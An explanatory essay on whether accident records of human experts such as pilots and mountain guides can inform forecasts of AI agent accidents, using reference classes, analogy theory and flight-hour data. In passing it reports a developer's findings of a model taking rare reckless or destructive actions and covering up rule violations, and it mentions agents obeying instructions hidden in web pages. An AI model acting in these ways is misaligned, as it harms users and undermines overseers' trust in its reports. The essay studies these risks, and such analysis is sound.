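# Testing whether human expert accident records can inform forecasts about AI agents

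## What is claimed when human accident records are applied to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, for instance by running code, sending messages or placing orders. Capable agents are recent, so forecasters have little history of them to learn from. Investigators and insurers have counted the accidents of human experts such as pilots, surgeons and drivers for decades, and people who argue about the safety of AI agents borrow from those records. They usually disagree about whether an agent able to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by accident.

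In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses the worry that an AI system with the goal of keeping the water behind a dam at a set level might flood a town to do it. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful system but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a system that can rewire brains but is still "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker thinks intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

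Pinker argues from the nature of intelligence and doesn't use accident statistics. Another argument is based on pilots' accident records: more qualified pilots crash less per hour, so more capable agents will cause fewer accidents per task.

People who expect the opposite also cite human experts. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the model its best-aligned release so far, meaning the one whose behaviour came closest to what its developers intended, but also the release that probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow her to more remote places. Similarly, Anthropic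 found that the model's reckless or destructive actions were unusually rare but did more damage when they occurred. Users also watch a capable model less closely and find its methods harder to follow.

These are a company's judgements of its own product, and the guide is imaginary. But the comparison shows why both camps use human experts. They are the other highly capable performers whose mistakes people have counted at length, and expertise leads them to make fewer blunders but also takes them into situations where the remaining blunders do more harm.

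### The terms of the argument

An *accident* here means harm that the agent did not aim at, including harm from a risk it knowingly took. If a mountain guide leads a client across a slope she knows is unstable and the client dies, the death is an accident, but it would not be one if she cut the client's rope to kill him. Pinker's "blunders of misunderstanding" are therefore only one kind of accident. Anthropic calls a model's actions reckless when the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicit safety constraints, though it does not use the word to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. Harm from such actions is also an accident if the model did not aim at it. Even if brilliant systems never misunderstood their instructions, they could still cause accidents by knowingly taking risks.

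A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. The *base rate* is how often that outcome occurred in the class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, which predicts one driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city and narrows the set by age or type of car when it knows more.

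*Exposure* is the amount of activity during which an accident could have happened, such as hours flown, miles driven or tasks run. It turns a count into a rate:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ exposure

Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview. Nobody can compare this count with a pilot's record without knowing how many tasks the model ran. The company did give a rate for one kind of misconduct, covering up a rule violation. It reported fewer than one clear case per million transcripts of Claude Code, its coding agent.

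A forecaster also needs to know exposure to convert an accident rate back into a number of accidents. If a new agent causes a quarter as many accidents per task as the old one, but users give it ten times as many tasks, there will be two and a half times as many accidents. The pilot argument's conclusion that accidents *per task* will fall can therefore be true while the total number of accidents grows.

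*Outcome-based training* rewards an agent for the measured result of a task, regardless of how the agent reached it. A flight instructor can fail a student for a dangerous approach that happened to end in a good landing, but training that scores only the landing would reward that student. So "more capable" may describe an agent that has become better at getting results without being taught to get them safely, whereas "more qualified" usually implies that a pilot has been taught both.

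### Four uses of a human record

People take at least four different things from the accident record of human experts. The figures in this table are invented.

| Use | Taken from pilots | Claim about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Experienced pilots have 2 accidents per 100,000 hours | Agents will have about 2 per 100,000 hours of work |
| Slope | Novices have 8, so experience goes with a fourfold drop | Accidents per task will fall as agents become more capable |
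| Mechanism | Experience teaches pilots to notice trouble early | Capable agents will notice trouble early |
| Counterexample | One superbly skilled pilot flew recklessly and crashed | Skill alone does not guarantee caution |

A claim about the level of the accident rate is the most demanding of these. A forecaster can apply pilots' accident rate to agents only if nearly everything that affects the rate matches: the difficulty of the tasks, the state of the equipment, the supervision, the threshold for recording an accident, and what the performer stands to lose. The effects of mismatches multiply, so if five such conditions could each raise or lower the rate by a factor of three, the true rate for agents could be anywhere from 1/243 of the human rate to 243 times it. The errors will seldom all go in the same direction, but a forecaster can't tell their directions from the pilots' data.

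Applying only the slope, meaning how accident risk changes with skill, requires fewer similarities between humans and agents, because some of the mismatches cancel. A pilot's accident rate can be written as *k* × *f*(*s*), where *s* is skill, *f* describes how risk changes with skill, and *k* collects everything that affects novices and experts alike, such as weather and aircraft quality. Dividing the expert's rate by the novice's cancels *k*, so it doesn't matter that agents have no weather, as long as *s* means the same sort of thing for humans and agents and *k* stays constant as *s* rises. For mountaineering guides, *k* changes with skill because better guides get harder climbs. A forecaster who applies the slope to agents more skilled than any human is also extrapolating beyond the data.

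The pilot argument is about how much the accident rate falls. People can easily mistake it for a claim that the rate is low, because "fewer accidents" sounds like "few accidents". If the starting rate is unknown, the rate after a fourfold fall is also unknown.

A mechanism that explains human accident records can apply to AI agents even if they resemble humans only in the cause it names. Pilots may fly carefully because they would die in a crash, because an examiner can take away their licence, or because they have seen small problems grow. Each of these is a separate claim about why skill and safety go together, and researchers can look for each cause directly in an agent. A mechanism predicts only the direction of an effect, not its size, and the prediction holds only if no other cause outweighs it.

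Offering a counterexample is the least demanding use of accident records. One sound case of a skilled but reckless expert refutes the claim that competence always brings caution. The case is sound if the expert had the relevant skill and the harm came from a risk they recognised. The expert need not resemble an AI agent, because the claim is about competence in general. However, a single case does not refute the claim that competence *usually* brings caution, and no human case can refute a claim that is only about AI agents.

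Pinker's position is close to the universal form, since he includes balancing goals in his definition of intelligence. He could answer that a reckless expert is, to that extent, not intelligent. That would make his claim true by definition, but the claim would then no longer predict what a highly capable agent will do, because nobody could know whether an agent was "intelligent" in this sense before seeing whether it was careful. Anthropic's guide is not yet a counterexample, because the system card describes a plausible mechanism but cites no actual guides or falls.

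### The reference class problem

Anyone who wants a level or a slope has to choose whose record to use, and sometimes the choice is easy. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped introduce the method, described its origin in a 2023 interview excerpted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. He and some colleagues in Israel were writing a school textbook, and each privately estimated how long it would take to finish. The estimates ranged from about a year and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. The man said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven or eight years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but had not used it.

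Textbook teams were an obvious reference class. Kahneman admitted that most cases are harder. For a director's next film, the class could be that director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by an experienced competitive forecaster, uses the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. Male life expectancy in North Korea is 68. His father lived to 70, his grandfather to 82, and his brother died at 46. Dictators of small countries might be a better class than any of these, and dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi might be better still, but that class has only one member. The essay concludes that the choice of reference class depends on a model of the world. A demographer and a political scientist choose different classes because they have different causes of death in mind.

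Choosing which accident records to apply to an AI agent is an instance of the reference class problem. A case belongs to indefinitely many classes with different base rates, and the data do not determine which class to use. For an AI agent that manages a company's servers, the candidates could include airline captains, junior system administrators, surgeons, autopilots or industrial control software.

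The choice of how to average reference classes can matter more than the data. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system more capable than people in all areas. One quantity he considered is the share of species that die out over fifty years because a newly capable species arises. His inputs range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, nearly thirteen times their weighted geometric mean of 0.524%.

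His workings show that much of that spread comes from which species he counts as newly capable. He starts each calculation from the same estimate, that half of all megafauna (very large animal) species went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only newly capable species, the figure is 50%. If the class is the great apes, he divides by eight, since there are eight species and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, and gets 6.25%. If the class is all primates, he divides by 450 and gets 0.11%.

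The result also depends on how the figures are averaged. The largest inputs dominate an arithmetic mean, while very small ones have much more influence on a geometric mean. For the two figures 50% and 0.11%, the arithmetic mean is about 25%, and averaging the odds geometrically, as Freitas-Groff does, gives about 3%. (A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next most extreme value.) His figures for product defects, which look closer to the subject of accidents, also vary widely. They cover products such as recalled cars, withdrawn drugs and recalled meat, and the share with a serious defect ranges from about two in ten billion to 58.5%.

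### Whether any class is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human extinction caused by AI has no adequate reference class. They argue that a forecast's accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the old ones, which is a matter of degree. The similarity is greatest for coin tosses and lower for car accidents, where the choice of data might shift an estimate by, say, 20%, which insurers can tolerate. It is lower still for political upheavals, and even lower for extinction from AI. The classes they reject include accidents causing mass deaths, because such accidents give no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that past catastrophes can give qualitative insight, but they object to numerical estimates, and specifically to governments acting on estimates that nobody can justify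 to the public.

Their argument is about extinction, but most accidents that agents might cause are much more ordinary. An agent deleting the wrong database is closer to the insurers' end of their scale, and developers can build a record of such events from the agents themselves. For catastrophes, though, their argument applies strongly to claims about the level and hardly at all to claims about the mechanism or the counterexample, which don't need a base rate.

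Part of the disagreement is about the term "outside view". *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives the standard meanings. The inside view predicts from the details of the problem, while the outside view, or reference class forecasting, predicts from how similar past situations turned out. In conversation, people also use "outside view" for extending a trend, deferring to experts, or feeling that strange claims are usually false. Some forecasters want to drop the phrase because it is used so broadly. Reference class forecasting earned its reputation on problems with many close precedents, so that reputation doesn't justify trusting a loose analogy that is also called an outside view.

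Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes further in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He declines to argue about self-improving AI by analogy with the dawn of life or the invention of agriculture, and prefers to reason about causes even if that yields only weak, vague predictions. By the standard behind his refusal, an argument from a class of past cases is only an analogy if the new case differs from those cases more than they differ from each other. The argument from pilots to AI agents is an analogy by this standard, because an AI agent differs from any two airline captains more than they differ from each other. The captains may differ in age and temperament, but both passed similar examinations and both would be aboard the aircraft if it crashed. An analogy can still be useful, but it does not justify quoting the pilots' accident rate as the agents' base rate.

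The opposite view is almost as old as the method. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from October 2005, one participant proposed a reference class for events that supposedly have none. It would include every past occasion on which someone predicted an event unlike anything before it, and forecasters would count how often the predicted event happened. Another participant replied that if no class is immediately obvious, you cannot make one up and call the result an outside view. The proposal has some merit, because it would measure how far to trust people who say "this time is different", but it would not show what causes agents to have accidents.

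Freitas-Groff gives the fullest defence. He cites Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo, who held that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when both views are applied with equal skill, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. He also answers the complaint about "reference class tennis", in which each side argues from its preferred class. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that everyone can see which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his own exercise, the estimates of danger rise with the weight given to what humans did to other animals.

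That last point seems the strongest, because argument without reference classes has not worked well either. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about extinction risk. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median forecaster at 0.38%, and few people changed their minds. The estimates from Freitas-Groff's reference classes differ by more than that, but a reader can trace the difference to a particular step, such as dividing by eight or by 450, and argue about whether that step was right.

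Someone who expects AI agents to be safe because good pilots are safe assumes that accidents come mainly from lack of skill, while someone who expects harm because good mountain guides take on dangerous climbs assumes that accidents come mainly from the difficulty of what skilled people attempt. Because these assumptions are about causes, evidence from agents can bear on them even where human accident rates don't apply to agents.

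## Deciding which features have to match

Pilots who are more qualified crash less per hour. To find out whether agents' accidents have the same causes as pilots' accidents, a forecaster can write down a chain of causes that might explain this finding, then check whether each link exists in the agent. One such chain has five links.

| Link in pilots | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| Extra flying hours bring small mishaps and near misses | Did the agent meet near misses while it was becoming more capable? |
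| The pilot learns which signs come before trouble | Did training change the agent's behaviour after a near miss, or only after a failed task? |
| The pilot notices those signs in flight | Does the agent detect similar signs during a task? |
| The pilot turns back, though the passengers will be late | Does the agent stop when stopping means failing the task? |
| Turning back prevents the crash | Can the agent still prevent the harm once it has detected the danger? |

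The forecaster marks each link in the chain as present, absent or unknown in the agent. If any link is absent, the chain gives no reason to expect agents to follow the pilots' pattern. For example, an agent might detect every warning sign but carry on regardless because its training rewarded only finished tasks, in which case detecting the signs would prevent no accidents. More capable agents might still have fewer accidents for some other reason, but someone would have to identify that reason by studying agents.

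Other causes might also keep pilots safe, such as fear of dying or of losing a licence, and a forecaster can check the causal chain for each in the same way.

A feature of the human case is *structural* if changing it would change the accident rate, and *surface* if it wouldn't. Grey-haired captains may well crash less than other captains because they tend to be older and have more flying hours, but dyeing a captain's hair wouldn't change her risk of an accident. Shared vocabulary is also a surface feature. Pilots and software agents both work through "checklists", but a pilot's checklist prevents accidents only if a failed item keeps the aircraft on the ground. An agent's checklist has little in common with a pilot's except the name if the agent writes it and then ignores it.

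Which features have to match depends on what the forecaster wants to take from the human records. Pilots get tired and agents don't. This difference matters for the level of the accident rate, but not for the proportional change in that rate from novice to expert if tiredness multiplies both groups' rates equally.

### Why counting similarities fails

A similarity supports an analogy only if it is relevant to the conclusion, so the simpler approach of counting the ways agents resemble pilots and subtracting the ways they differ doesn't work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with swans and line segments. Being the same colour and being the same length are relations with the same logical properties (for example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody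 would conclude from this likeness that line segments of the same length do too.

The philosopher Mary Hesse made this point systematic in 1966 by setting out analogical arguments in a table with one column for the familiar case (the *source*) and one for the case in question (the *target*). Thomas Reid's 1785 argument about life on other planets can be laid out this way. He argued that they might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. Likenesses between the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons, are *horizontal relations*. *Vertical relations* hold within one column, for instance between having a moon and supporting life. Reid's similarities are all horizontal, so they don't show whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life.

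Hesse thought an acceptable argument from analogy had to meet three conditions. The source and target must share some observable properties. The vertical relations in the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Finally, the target must not be known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. Fluids are conserved, so by Hesse's standard the analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not.

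The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these conditions are somewhat too strict. Mathematicians use analogies between things with no observable properties. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. A square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter. This is a good reason to conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area, even though rectangles and boxes differ in many essential ways.

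Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposed two conditions to deal with this problem. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference. For the rectangles, the connection is a proof. Bartha would list the proof's assumptions and check whether any are known to fail for boxes. Differences that play no part in the proof don't matter. For pilots, the causal chain takes the place of the proof, and the right-hand column of the table above lists questions for checking each of its assumptions.

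An argument can pass Bartha's second condition while several links are still unknown, because the condition excludes only known critical differences. Passing it therefore establishes something rather weak. "Plausible" can mean that a hypothesis deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability, and the first doesn't imply the second. A chain with three unknown links could justify testing agents for those links, but not forecasting that accidents per task will fall fourfold.

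John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that general conditions of this sort are worth having. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) explains his view that each analogical inference depends on a local fact about the cases concerned, and that philosophers should stop looking for a universal schema. For example, Galileo saw points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight on the moon and inferred that it had mountains. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Norton seems right about this case, where nobody doubted that the moon had shadows. His view helps less when people disagree about whether the local fact holds, as they do about whether agents learn caution the way pilots do.

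### Matching relations instead of attributes

Psychologists reached a similar distinction by studying how people understand analogies. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) compares a battery to a reservoir, since both store potential energy and release it to power something. The analogy would be equally strong whether or not both also tended to be cylindrical.

Gentner's theory separates *attributes*, which belong to one object, from *relations*, which connect two or more. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they drop attributes, such as the sun's yellow color, and keep relations, such as the smaller body revolving around the larger one. The sun is both heavier and hotter than a planet, but only "heavier than" carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner explained this by the *systematicity principle*, which is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected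 system. Changing any one of mass, attraction, distance and orbit changes the others, but temperature isn't part of that system. She called a comparison with shared attributes but no shared relations, such as "a sunflower looks like the sun", a *mere appearance match*.

The five links in the pilots' chain form a connected system of this kind, while "both have checklists" is closer to the sunflower example. But a connected system can also mislead, because the theory doesn't distinguish relations that favour the conclusion from those that count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that Mars might support simple life. Mars is freezing today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars matches Antarctica more fully than ancient Mars does. Yet ancient Mars was probably the better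 place for life, because the cold that present-day Mars shares with Antarctica makes life less likely.

Agents and human experts can also share features that make accidents more likely. For example, airlines may press pilots to keep to a schedule, and developers may reward agents for speed. This likeness is structural because changing the pressure would change the accident rate, but it is no reason to think agents will be safe. The forecaster should therefore also write beside each link whether it raises or lowers the accident rate.

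### The extrapolator's circle

Checking the links from experience to safety in an agent requires knowledge of the agent. But if a forecaster knew enough about agents to confirm every link, she would already know that experience makes them safer and would not need the evidence from pilots. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott asks what justifies extrapolating to the target (here, agents) without testing it, and why the source (here, pilots) is needed if the target has been tested.

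Steel answers that researchers can limit the comparison to the stages where the source and target are likely to differ in a way that matters. He calls this method *comparative process tracing*, and his main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. Aflatoxin causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers therefore needed to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

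They compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase is similar in all three, but faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the poison also binds to DNA in liver cells and causes a particular mutation, which researchers reproduced in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model, though they had not followed the whole process in a living person.

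A stage late in the process is especially informative if every effect has to pass through it. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains the reasoning. If a change at the start of the chain still shows up at this late stage, then any differences between source and target at earlier stages weren't large enough to block it, and researchers needn't examine them. For an agent that manages a company's servers, one such stage could be the command that permanently deletes data. However an agent comes to lose a database by deleting it, it has to issue that command. Developers could test whether more capable versions check for a backup more often before issuing it. If they don't, whatever else those versions have learned isn't preventing accidents at that point. (The test would miss accidents that happen in other ways, such as an agent sending a confidential file to the wrong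 person.)

Khosrowi doubts that the method works as well for forecasts. Steel's researchers were explaining something that had already happened, since people had eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, but forecasters usually want to know about something that hasn't happened yet. Khosrowi gives the example of a programme that hands out free bed nets against malaria. The nets worked in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has ever had a free net, researchers can't learn from its statistics how people there would use one, because there is no variation in net use to study. They could find out by handing out nets there, but then they wouldn't need the first region's results.

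He suggests looking for other kinds of evidence about individual links. For example, researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes or ask local people what they would do with a net. Either could show in advance that a link is broken, though not how much malaria the programme would prevent.

Developers can count the routine accidents of AI agents already in use, so the circle matters mainly for agents more capable than any now running and for accidents so rare that no count exists. In those cases, a forecaster has to rely on tests of single links, such as hiding a warning sign in a simulated task and recording how often the agent stops. Like the tests on mosquitoes, these can show that a link is missing, but they can't provide an accident rate.

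### How people choose comparisons

People rarely work through a causal chain before they use an analogy. In the best-known experiments on this, Gick and Holyoak (1980, *Analogical Problem Solving*) gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

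Some students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. He needed his whole army to capture it, but mines on the roads would explode under any large force. He split the army into small groups and sent them down different roads to arrive at the same time. Of the students who read this story and were told it might help, 76% proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of those who read no story.

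A third group read a version in which the general split his army in the same way, but to stage a parade the whole country could see. Only 49% of them proposed converging rays. The troop movements were the same in both stories, so the difference came from the problem they solved. The students made better use of the analogy when more of the causal structure matched.

However, they seldom noticed the analogy on their own. In another of the experiments, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant stories. When the experimenters said that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 students solved the puzzle, compared with 3 of 15 without that remark. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. These groups were small, but Pedone et al. (2001) describe the same pattern across the early experiments: about 10% of people found the solution with no story,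 about 30% after a story, and roughly another 50% once they had the hint.

Surface features strongly influence whether people notice an analogy. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) write that people spontaneously transfer solutions much less often between problems that come from different fields and look different. Even irrelevant details of the setting may matter. Needham and Begg (1991) describe a study in which spontaneous transfer did not appear when a new experimenter handed out the puzzle in a different ink and typeface. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus tested recall and judgement separately. Their participants read a set of stories, and about a week later read new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind. They most easily recalled stories with similar characters and objects, but when asked which comparisons supported sound inferences,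 they preferred those with the same causal structure.

A bad analogy can also do harm. Gick and Holyoak wrote a version of the fortress story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of its ten readers, compared with 13 of the 30 other students, proposed cutting a path to the tumour or inserting a tube, although the puzzle ruled out an operation. Good analogies narrowed people's thinking too. Of the students with no story, 28% thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress.

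The experiments give a reason to distrust the first comparison that comes to mind, but they used students and puzzles with known answers, so they don't measure how often forecasters choose the wrong reference class. A forecaster who starts with pilots may also overlook ways agents can fail that pilots can't, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. Comparing several cases seems to help. According to Needham and Begg, people solved more problems after reading three analogous stories than after one, but only if they compared the stories with each other. Someone who compares pilots with surgeons and mountain guides before turning to agents has to work out what the three have in common, which excludes anything specific to flying.

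### Forecasting from several weighted cases

Two groups of researchers have turned this advice into forecasting methods. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested one of them, *structured analogies*, in their 2007 paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. An expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar each is to the new situation, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new situation. An administrator then applies a fixed rule to these answers to produce the forecast, so the expert can't adjust it to fit a hunch.

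Green and Armstrong gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked how they would end. Experts who used their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That last group may have done better because they knew more about conflicts. Almost nobody could meet those conditions when making forecasts about AI agents, because they would need direct experience of a past case that resembles a highly capable agent.

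Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer studied a related method in *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012). They took a set of past cases and weighted each by its rated similarity to the new one:

forecast = sum of (similarity × outcome) ÷ sum of similarities

In one study, private equity investors forecast the return on a current project and then considered comparable past investments, which gave them a less optimistic picture. In another, a weighted average of many films predicted revenue better than a single remembered film did.

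Both methods protect against relying on a single vivid analogy, but they leave the forecaster to decide what "similar" means. Suppose pilots have 2 accidents per 100,000 hours and system administrators have 20 (both figures are invented). A forecaster who rates pilots 8 for similarity to an AI agent and administrators 2 gets a forecast of 5.6. One who reverses the scores gets 16.4. If the first forecaster rated pilots highly because agents sound calm and professional, the forecast will depend on that surface likeness. The methods did well on conflicts and films, but there the past cases and the new one were at least the same kind of event. Neither result shows how well the methods would work across the larger gap between humans and agents.

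### Reweighting the human record

Sometimes the forecaster knows about a particular difference between the two groups and can correct for it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal inference, gave the conditions for doing this in *External Validity* (2014). Their simplest *transport formula* is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here *y* is the outcome, and do(*x*) means that someone sets *x*, as in a trial, instead of just observing it. The letter *z* stands for a condition that affects the result, the asterisk marks the target population, and Σ_z means "add up over all values of *z*". The formula averages the source's results for each value of *z*, weighting each by how common that value is in the target population. If a trial in Los Angeles measured a treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older, researchers can predict the effect in New York by giving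 the older groups more weight.

The same averaging works for accident rates if the weights are shares of exposure. Suppose experts have 1 accident per 100,000 hours in easy conditions and 20 in hard ones. If 5% of their hours are hard, their overall rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

If agents spend half their hours on hard work, the formula gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5

The overall rate is more than five times higher, although the rate within each condition is the same. A forecaster who copied the experts' 1.95 would be badly wrong, but anyone with the breakdown by condition could correct the error.

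The breakdown also shows how a more skilled agent can have a higher accident rate. Suppose a more capable agent halves both rates, to 0.5 and 10, and its users then raise the share of hard work from 5% to 50%. Its overall rate rises from 1.95 to 5.25. The overall rate is higher than before whenever hard work exceeds about 15% of the total. Anthropic's mountaineering guide example describes the same effect, which is compatible with the pilot argument if "fewer accidents per task" means fewer on tasks of equal difficulty.

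The forecaster needs a causal reason for choosing the condition *z*, though. Pearl and Bareinboim also consider a case in which *z* is how well people speak the language, a surface feature like the captain's grey hair. Language skill has no effect on the treatment but is correlated with age, which nobody measured. If the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in language skill, the original result carries over unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error.

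A more serious difficulty is that the figure of 10.5 is correct only if agents have the same accident rate as human experts within each condition, and that is what people dispute. If agents have 100 accidents per 100,000 hours of hard work, the overall rate is 50.5, and if they have 2, it is 1.5. The formula can't be used to choose between these, because its rates within each condition come entirely from humans.

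Khosrowi separates three levels at which populations can differ. They may have a different mix of conditions, a condition may have a stronger or weaker effect in one population, or the causal link may be missing altogether. Reweighting corrects only for the first. In his example, extra lessons in one school system help pupils review the material, so they gain more from ordinary schooling. In another, classmates look down on pupils who need extra lessons, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse. Adjusting for the number of extra lessons would then push the prediction in the wrong direction.

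The tasks that are hard for agents may not be the ones that are hard for people. A night landing in fog is hard for a pilot because she can't see the runway. Software that reads instruments might land as reliably then as at noon, but make a serious mistake when the control tower sends an ambiguous message. To find out which tasks are hard for agents, developers would have to run agents on both kinds and count the accidents. They would then have the agents' own rates and wouldn't need the pilots'. Reweighting is therefore most useful for applying a record from one group to a closely related one, such as from an agent doing mostly easy work to the same agent doing mostly hard work.

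### When surface likeness is still evidence

Surface features can indicate the presence of something that causes the outcome, even when they don't cause it themselves. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and later tests showed that it did. Archaeologists also reason from appearances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ancient Peruvian pots with odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use such marks to identify their own work in a shared kiln, so the ancient marks probably served the same purpose.

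Similarity can also be useful when nobody knows the causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too, although he had no causal theory linking the twelve properties to this attraction. He treated the list as a reason to test the prediction, which turned out to be correct.

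Surface similarity is stronger evidence of structural similarity when the two reliably occur together. A person who talks like an experienced captain has usually flown a great deal, because there are few other ways to learn to talk like that. An agent built on a language model can learn the same phrases from text without ever having come close to a crash, so its fluent talk about safety margins is much weaker evidence of caution than the same talk from a pilot. Similarity between two versions of one agent is stronger evidence. If they share a developer, a training method and most of their training data, they probably also share many causes of accidents that nobody has yet identified, so the older version's accident record is a better starting point for a forecast than any pilot's.

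## Checking what the human record shows: exposure, selection and severity

The pilot argument starts from the claim that more qualified pilots crash less per hour. A forecaster can check this claim without knowing anything about AI. If it is false, or true for a reason unrelated to skill, she can learn little from it about agents. Errors usually come from miscounting how much the pilots flew, from overlooking the pilots who quit or died, or from recording only some of the accidents.

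### The killing zone

In 2001 Paul Craig, a flight instructor and researcher, published *The Killing Zone*, a book about accidents in *general aviation* (all flying except commercial and military). He plotted fatal accidents against the pilots' total flight hours and found that they clustered between about 50 and 350 hours. He suggested that pilots at this stage have mastered the controls and become overconfident, but have little experience of rare emergencies. According to General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026), the book's third edition adds accidents from 2012 to 2023 and still puts the greatest risk in that range.

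Craig's graphs counted accidents, and a count can have a hump even if every pilot faces the same risk. Flying is expensive, so many pilots log a few hundred hours and few log thousands. Suppose 10,000 pilots have about 200 hours, 500 have about 3,000, and 1% of each group crash in a year. The first group will have 100 accidents and the second 5. Someone who saw only the accidents might conclude that flying with 200 hours' experience is twenty times as dangerous as flying with 3,000.

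William Knecht, a researcher at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began by fitting curves to the hump. *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (Knecht, 2012) used eight sets of accidents from 1983 to 2011. The curves fitted well, but they described accident counts, so they could not show whether pilots with a given number of flight hours had more accidents because their risk was higher or because more flying was done at that level of experience.

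Knecht (2015), in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, needed pilots who had not crashed. He used a sample of 67,687 pilots and their accidents between January 2003 and August 2007 that killed or seriously hurt someone.

| | With an instrument rating | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who had such an accident | 832 | 1,036 |
| Pilots who did not | 27,528 | 38,291 |
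| Estimated hours flown per year by the group | 7,805,950 | 2,630,452 |

An instrument rating qualifies a pilot to fly by instruments alone, for instance in cloud. Knecht sorted pilots with this rating into 100-hour bands of flight time and counted the accident pilots and accident-free pilots in each. The two counts correlated at 0.845. Squaring this gives about 0.71, so the number of pilots in each band could account for roughly 71% of the variation in accidents. Most of Craig's hump therefore reflects how many pilots have those hours.

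A smaller hump remained when Knecht divided the number of accident pilots in each band by the total number of pilots in that band. Risk rose after pilots got their licences, peaked and then declined, as Craig had proposed, but it declined much more slowly than he had suggested. Risk might stay relatively high well beyond 2,000 hours.

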